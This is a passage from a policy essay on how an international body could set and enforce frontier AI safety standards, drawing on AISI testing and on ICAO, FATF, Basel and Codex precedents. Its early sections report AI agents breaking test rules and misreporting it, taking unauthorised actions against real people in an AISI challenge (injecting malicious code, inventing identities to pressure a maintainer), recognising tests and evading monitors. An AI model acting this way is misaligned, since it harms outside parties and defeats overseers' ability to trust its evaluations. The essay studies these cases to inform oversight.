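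AISI also caught models cheating. It gave five models hacking puzzles with clear rules, and all five sometimes broke the rules, for example by searching for answers online or attacking machines outside the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have overestimated the models' skill.

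More capable models did not clearly cheat more. AISI thought developers' training techniques had a large effect on cheating, and outsiders seldom see those techniques in detail. AISI could measure the cheating, but OpenAI and Anthropic were better placed to find its cause. An outside body could therefore set a limit on cheating more easily than tell a developer how to train a model that stays below it.

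AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that, on simulated networks, it could carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. Forkast reported that Astra wrote malicious code, invented identities and slipped malware into code repositories.

#### AISI's own accident

A similar attack had already reached the real internet from one of AISI's own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the misuse filters, as its arrangements with the developers allow. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software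 project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI had no system designed to watch the agents as they worked. Some faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

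The incident shows that an outside tester can discover a new danger and, through its own mistakes, expose the public to it. Developers have made similar mistakes despite knowing their models better. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, three Anthropic models under test entered the systems of three organisations without permission, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

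#### Two institutes with different budgets

America's CAISI has had access much like AISI's. By May 2026 it had agreements with all five leading American laboratories, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI could test models in classified settings. But in July AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found.

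Money and staff are a plausible explanation, though comparing two institutes can't prove it. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. CAISI may also have found weaknesses that it could report only in secret, and the administration had already stopped it in June from publishing its assessments.

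Those figures put AISI's budget at about $80 million a year. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a European laboratory that would cost at least €10 billion a year, more than 100 times as much. A body could learn a great deal by testing other people's models, at a small fraction of the cost of building its own.

### Refused and shortened access

AISI's record depends on developers' consent. In spring 2026, that consent gave AISI more access than the EU's law gave the Commission. AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's power to demand access did not begin until August.

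In September AISI lost access too. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received it. Later that month, Politico reported that a White House office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI access to the models they released on 22 September until American officials had tested them. ITPro reported that a US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

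More expertise would not have helped AISI here, because the objection was to its nationality. An international body would be even more vulnerable to such objections. The June export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, would have cut off most of an international testing team the day they took effect.

Access can also be too short. Under the June executive order, American officials get at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. In AISI's July challenge, agents misbehaved in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. If each run independently carried that risk, a tester with time for only ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

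Even with more time, testers could miss problems, because a model that behaves well because it detects a test could pass many tests and still misbehave in use. Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra had detected the test in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length.

### Borrowing engineers

A standards body could gain knowledge through secondment, in which a developer lends it engineers for a year or two. These engineers would know how laboratories currently train models and where tests are easy to fool. But an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass it. Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft also shows how dependent an overseer can become on the expertise of the company it oversees.

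Hiring people outright reduces that conflict but may not end suspicion. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up Anthropic shares to lead CAISI in April 2026, but the administration removed him after four days in the job. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government.

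A standards body could borrow staff from several developers, let them help design tests, and bar them from setting the pass mark or judging their employer's models. That would protect the body's independence but exclude some of its best-informed people from its most important decisions.

### Access by right

A tester with a legal right of access does not need to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. The AI Act now gives the Commission such a right. To be useful, the right must specify the kind of access. AISI tests models with their filters off, but a developer required only to provide "access" might offer the public version. The tester also needs enough time and computing power, and strong security, since anyone wanting to steal or misuse an unreleased model could target the tester instead of the developer.

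The drawback is greater dependence on governments. An international body has no legislature of its own, so each state would have to write the body's access into national law and could later take it away.

Governments may also want to set the test and judge the results themselves. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set a secret threshold for hacking ability and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes bringing in existing federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and would be independent of developers because they take no money from them. But the centres' contracts come from the Defense Department, which the agency is part of.

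### Fixing the result and leaving the method open

A standards body can also reduce how much it needs to know by writing a lasting standard for the result and leaving the method to guidance that experts update every few months. For example, a standard might require a developer to be able to stop any of its agents within one minute and to prove it in an unannounced drill. The guidance would explain how to run the drill on the latest systems.

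The EU already works partly this way. The Act sets the duties and the code describes how to meet them. When the Commission sent its safety questions in August, it included guidance on how outside evaluators should examine a model.

This shifts power to whoever writes the guidance. If the guidance let developers choose the day of the drill, they could prepare for it, and passing would mean much less. Developers would have the most current knowledge to write the guidance, but also the most to gain from weakening it. The standards body could keep a veto and make each version expire after six months, but it would need enough experts of its own to recognize a bad version.

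### What an outside body can write now

Some standards need agreement more than inside knowledge. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* summarises a 2024 plan by the American standards agency NIST. The plan listed terminology, shared testing practices and incident response plans among the subjects ready for standards, and methods for explaining a model's internal workings among those that needed more science first. The tests and incidents of 2026 suggest a similar division.

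| Subject of the standard | Can an outside body write it well now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and categories of incident | Yes | It mainly requires agreement |
| Reporting and recovery after incidents | Yes | Recent cases show what to record and whom to warn |
| Test logs and containment | Yes, with developers' advice | Testers have learned from their own failures |
| Limits on hacking ability | Only with frequent updates | Ability can double in less than five months |
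| Proof that an agent will not deceive people | Not yet | Models can recognise tests and hide their reasoning |

Test logs deserve priority because results alone can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task like booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A standards body could require a record of every step without first deciding which steps are dangerous.

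Developers have not solved the problem of deception either. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. A standard that relied on reading a model's reasoning could become useless with the next release, even if developers wrote the standard.

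OpenAI had evidence that outsiders lacked. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as the earlier model. A standards body could ask for such results without running a laboratory, but it would need a way to check that OpenAI had counted the alerts fairly.

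## Will standards be followed if their author controls nothing?

A standard-setting body could understand frontier models perfectly and still publish tests that every developer ignored. Supporters of a combined design see this as the main weakness of separation, because they think only an organisation that controls development can count on developers to follow its rules. Four international bodies are a test of that claim because they write standards for airlines, banks and food producers without owning any of them.

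| Body | What it writes | Members | How it decides | Where the pressure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Aviation safety standards | 193 states | Two-thirds of a 36-state Council, unless most members then object | Other states restrict a country's airlines |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Rules against money laundering and terrorist financing | Nearly 40, in a network of more than 200 jurisdictions | Consensus | Foreign banks become wary of listed countries |
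| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Rules on banks' capital and other safeguards | 45 central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions | Consensus | Members review one another's rules |
| Codex Alimentarius Commission | Food safety and labelling standards | 188 countries and the EU | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority vote | Countries bring trade disputes at the WTO |

### Aviation audits and the American market

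ICAO's procedure makes a standard easy to adopt and hard to reject. Technical experts write a draft, and the Council adopts it if 24 of its 36 states agree. All 193 members then have three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless at least 97 do, according to a chapter in Microsoft's collection on global governance. By contrast, 13 votes can be enough to block a draft in SC 42.

A country that does not want to follow an ICAO standard can file a "difference", a notice that its own rules depart from the standard. Other countries can still adopt the standard, but they may later refuse approvals to that country's airlines because of the difference, which gives it a reason to comply eventually.

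ICAO also audits governments and publishes the results. It reports that by January 2025 it had audited 187 countries, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. It cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Much of the pressure to comply comes from the United States, which rates other countries' regulators against ICAO's standards. If a country receives the lower rating, Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* allows an exception for flights on aircraft leased with their crews from a properly supervised airline.

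The United States put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021. Skift (2023) reported that Aeromexico could not fly its newly delivered planes to the United States, and that the head of Mexico's airline association put the industry's losses at more than $1 billion, though she had an obvious interest in giving a large figure. The United States restored the higher rating in September 2023, after giving Mexico's regulator technical help. ICAO wrote the standards, but the United States made them expensive to ignore by restricting access to its market.

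It is harder to tell whether ICAO's own audits improve safety. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives each country a score, the percentage of applicable audit questions on which it was satisfactory. The average for 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Most of the improvement was in preparation for oversight:

| Part of a country's oversight | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
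|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Surveillance of airlines and others | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Fixing known safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

Governments evidently found it easier to write rules and train inspectors than to make companies fix what the inspectors found. An AI standards body that audited national regulators could likewise find that governments everywhere had passed new laws but that few models had been withdrawn.

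ICAO also compared successive audits of the same countries. Scores rose in 50 cases and fell in 39. If rises and falls were equally likely, chance alone would produce at least 50 rises about one time in seven. The average rise was 21 points and the average fall was 15, which is somewhat better evidence of progress. But ICAO audits almost every country, so it had no comparison group and cannot show how countries would have done without audits.

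Countries that follow ICAO's standards more closely tend to have fewer airline deaths. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, found that airline fatalities were related to a country's compliance, as well as to its national income and population. In an earlier thesis, Spence (2013) found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, regardless of a country's wealth. Neither result proves that the standards saved lives, because a government that takes safety seriously may both follow them and prevent crashes in other ways.

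### The grey list

FATF relies on peer review. About five experts, usually from other member countries, visit a country for around ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members meet to settle the final report. FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" if the country promises to fix them, or on its "black list" if it does not cooperate. It has grey-listed its own members, including Turkey and South Africa. FATF updates the lists three times a year. In June 2026, it took Algeria and Namibia off the grey list after inspectors visited both (FATF, 2026).

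Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but foreign banks may respond by checking payments more closely or by ending their dealings with the country's banks. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, measured the effect in 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. They first compared each country's financial flows around its listing with the flows they would expect given its economy and world conditions, using machine learning to choose which conditions to account for. They then looked for a sudden change on the date FATF published its decision.

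Money coming into listed countries fell by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a GDP of $200 billion a year, that is $650 million to $1.3 billion a quarter. The second method showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the listing was published, even though banks could often see the decision coming. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because many banks' compliance software changes a country's risk category only when FATF makes its official announcement. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss.

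Other research is mixed. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a study for the International Monetary Fund, also found a large fall in capital inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work on bank payment messages that found listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, but also a study of 38 tax havens that found little effect. Banks consult many other lists and buy risk profiles of individual customers, so they may sometimes learn little from a grey-listing.

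*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that FATF's lists significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. A finance minister who expects a listing to drive away foreign banks has reason to pass a law even if the banks would actually stay.

Passing a law does not ensure that money launderers are caught. Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure laundering, and they point out that some of the missing money may have moved to informal channels or cryptocurrency. They also cite an argument that listing can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI developer under similar pressure might hire a compliance team and write a safety framework without changing how it trains models.

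### Banking rules and tinned fish

The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force, but its members promise to adopt them for their internationally active banks. About a dozen countries wrote the first Basel Accord, which set how much capital banks must hold against losses, and more than 100 eventually adopted it. Countries outside the committee had a reason to adopt it too, because a bank that meets a recognised standard can find it easier to borrow and do business abroad.

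The Basel Committee's own members have been less reliable. In 2014 its reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", partly because of an exemption for some derivatives trades, but the EU kept the exemption. The United States was still finishing its adoption of Basel III in 2024, 14 years after the committee agreed on it. Embarrassment in front of other regulators seems to work less well on a large economy whose banks other countries need.

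Codex, which two UN agencies set up in the 1960s, has no inspectors and no list. Its standards gained force in 1995, when the WTO's agreements took effect. At the time, the EU allowed only one species of fish, common in European waters, to be sold as tinned sardines. The Codex standard let Peru sell a related Pacific species as sardines if the label made clear which kind it was. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade that the EU should have based its rule on the Codex standard. The EU then changed the rule. The same article could cover a jailbreak test.

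In 1995 Codex members approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, and the United States and Canada used those limits in a WTO case against the EU's ban on hormone-treated meat. They won in 1998, but the EU kept its ban, and the United States put tariffs on about $117 million a year of European goods. The EU accepted the tariffs to keep a policy its voters cared about, and governments probably care more about frontier AI than about beef. The WTO threat is also weaker now. The United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges, so since December 2019 a country that loses a case has been able to stall the ruling by appealing, because there are too few judges to hear the appeal.

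So a standards body can have some power without controlling development. But each of these bodies depends on others to make its standards matter, and their pressure has worked better on Mexico and Peru's rivals in the fish trade than on a large economy defending something it values.

### Pressure on AI developers

Governments could apply the American system of aviation ratings to AI. A country with a large market would rate other countries' AI regulators against an international standard. If a regulator failed, developers in its country could keep selling their existing models in that market but could not introduce new ones. This is milder than the import bans in Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying countries, so a government might be more willing to use it. It would also harm those developers quickly. Mexico's aviation downgrade lasted 28 months. At the rate three American developers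 released models in the second half of 2026, a freeze of that length would keep out about 50 new models.

The freeze would also hurt the country imposing it, because its companies would have to use older models than their foreign competitors. The United States could go without new flights from Mexico more easily than most countries could go without new American AI. Several large markets acting together would share that disadvantage.

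FATF's experience suggests that private companies could add to the pressure on AI developers. Cloud providers, app stores and payment firms stand between many developers and their customers, as banks do between a listed country and the world economy. If an international body listed developers that had failed its safety standard, these firms might demand extra checks from those developers or stop serving them. The firms would need a reason to act, such as liability for harm done by a listed developer's model. Some of the largest cloud companies also build frontier models, so they might enforce the list more eagerly against rivals than against themselves. If business returned as slowly as it has to countries leaving FATF's grey list, a developer listed by mistake could suffer long after the mistake was corrected.

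Chip suppliers could act before a model exists, although export controls like those in Belfield's plan would encourage a country to make its own chips. The threat of withholding chips would be strongest against a newcomer that still had to buy most of its hardware.

**Insurance** could make a standard worth following even where no government required it. Marine insurers normally want a ship to have a certificate from a classification society, which checks its hull and machinery, and an AI insurer could ask for a safety certificate. Suppose the insurer thinks a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion claim, an expected cost of $20 million a year. If following the standard would halve that chance, the insurer could cut the annual premium by up to $10 million, and the full discount would more than cover a certificate costing $5 million.

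Insurance can push developers to follow standards only where they would have to pay for the harm they cause. An insurer has no reason to charge for damage that a court would never make its customer pay for, and the richest developers could go without a policy. The worst disasters could also cost more than any insurer could pay. A law requiring insurance for internal tests as well as products would help close some of these gaps, because it would cover accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

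Governments also buy AI models, so a health service or tax office could refuse to buy one whose developer had not met the standard. A group of governments using the same contract terms would be a very large buyer, and they could do this without first passing a new law or winning a trade dispute. But armed forces might prefer fewer safeguards, in which case one ministry's purchases would undermine another's.

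### A small club or every country?

All these pressures depend on who has agreed to the standard. A developer could ignore a market freeze by three small countries, while a standard backed by every country might take years to negotiate. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. It found that 118 countries, about 61% of the UN's members and mostly developing countries, were in none of them. Only the seven members of the G7 were in all of them.

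Small groups have advantages. *International AI Institutions* notes that clubs such as the G7 and OECD can often move faster because their members already agree on much. FATF began with the G7, the European Commission and eight other countries, and the Basel Committee began with a group of rich countries. Both clubs included the places where most of the world's big banks did business, so outsiders had to deal with their members even if they disliked the rules.

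The 118 countries might still follow an AI club's standard for the same reason, but nobody from those countries would have helped to write it. The club could then miss harm that falls mainly on outsiders. If it had no African members, for example, it might approve a safeguard without noticing that it failed in Swahili. According to Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, large economies unintentionally reduced trade finance in weaker economies when they imposed new rules on banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Morse used a standard model of trade between pairs of countries and linked financial cooperation to significant falls in exports.

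The September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models had supporters from several continents, but neither the United States nor China was among them at its launch. Basel's founders governed the banks their rules covered, whereas the countries behind the Call would mostly be writing rules for companies based elsewhere. Their best source of pressure would be their combined markets.

Universal membership does not guarantee agreement either. ICAO took so long over aircraft emissions that the EU brought in its own scheme and applied it to foreign airlines. ICAO members eventually reached a compromise, but China and Russia refused to join the voluntary first phase, which runs to the end of 2026. A majority can publish a standard over the objections of powerful members, but it can't make them want to follow it. In 2012, Codex settled a dispute over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner,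 by 69 votes to 67, and the EU and China went on banning the drug.

ICAO's way of adopting safety standards may be a better model for AI than either a club or a vote of all countries. A small council, with seats for both frontier countries and others, could adopt an urgent test, which would take effect unless most members objected. The United States or China could file a public notice that it would not comply, instead of blocking the test for everybody. Other governments would then know which country had refused and could decide whether to let its models in. WAICO's rules instead require members to try for consensus before they vote.

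Whether a standard is followed also depends on its subject. Microsoft's collection recommends starting with subjects on which rival powers already agree, perhaps preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, and leaving military AI until later. Countries have negotiated 13 international agreements on particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on a definition of terrorism. They might likewise agree on how to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen before they agree on what makes AI "safe" in general.

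### Where AI is different

Aviation and banking standards apply to thousands of companies in nearly 200 countries, so few of the penalties for breaking them threaten a great power. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, most of them American or Chinese, and a bad rating for one of them would be close to a bad rating for its government. The United States could downgrade Mexico's aviation regulator without much fear of retaliation, but probably no country could do the same to the United States.

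AI developers are easier to monitor because there are few of them. An inspectorate could keep staff at every leading laboratory, which ICAO could never do at every airport. Enforcement is harder, because after an inspector reports a failure, some government has to decide whether to start a dispute over it.

Pressure to follow standards for open models has to come before release, because a market freeze would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. By contrast, a country can keep an aircraft out by refusing to let it land, and regulators can enforce most food and banking standards after the fact by taking a product off the shelves or making a bank raise more capital. For open models, insurance and conditions on chips or cloud services are therefore more useful than trade disputes.

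Timing is a problem even for models that stay on their developers' servers. At the rate AISI estimated in May 2026, the best models would become about two and a half times as capable at hacking during FATF's 27-week wait. An AI body could publish faster results for individual models, as testing institutes already do, and keep slow peer reviews for judging national regulators.

The military value of AI is the hardest difference to deal with. Governments follow most aviation standards willingly because they want their own citizens' flights to arrive, and a country gains little by cheating. But a government that secretly ignored an AI standard might gain a weapon or a lead in cyberattacks. Governments might also openly exempt their armed forces, as the aviation treaty exempts military aircraft, and the exemption could cover some of the most dangerous models. Nuclear inspectors can report a cheating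 country to the Security Council, but the same Microsoft collection warns that even this is unlikely to override a state's core security concerns.

Controlling development would not remove that temptation. A joint laboratory could stop its own training run in an afternoon, but it would have no more power than a standard-setting body over a country that refused to join and trained a model in secret. Both would need outside help, including inspectors who could find the data centre and governments willing to cut off its supply of chips.
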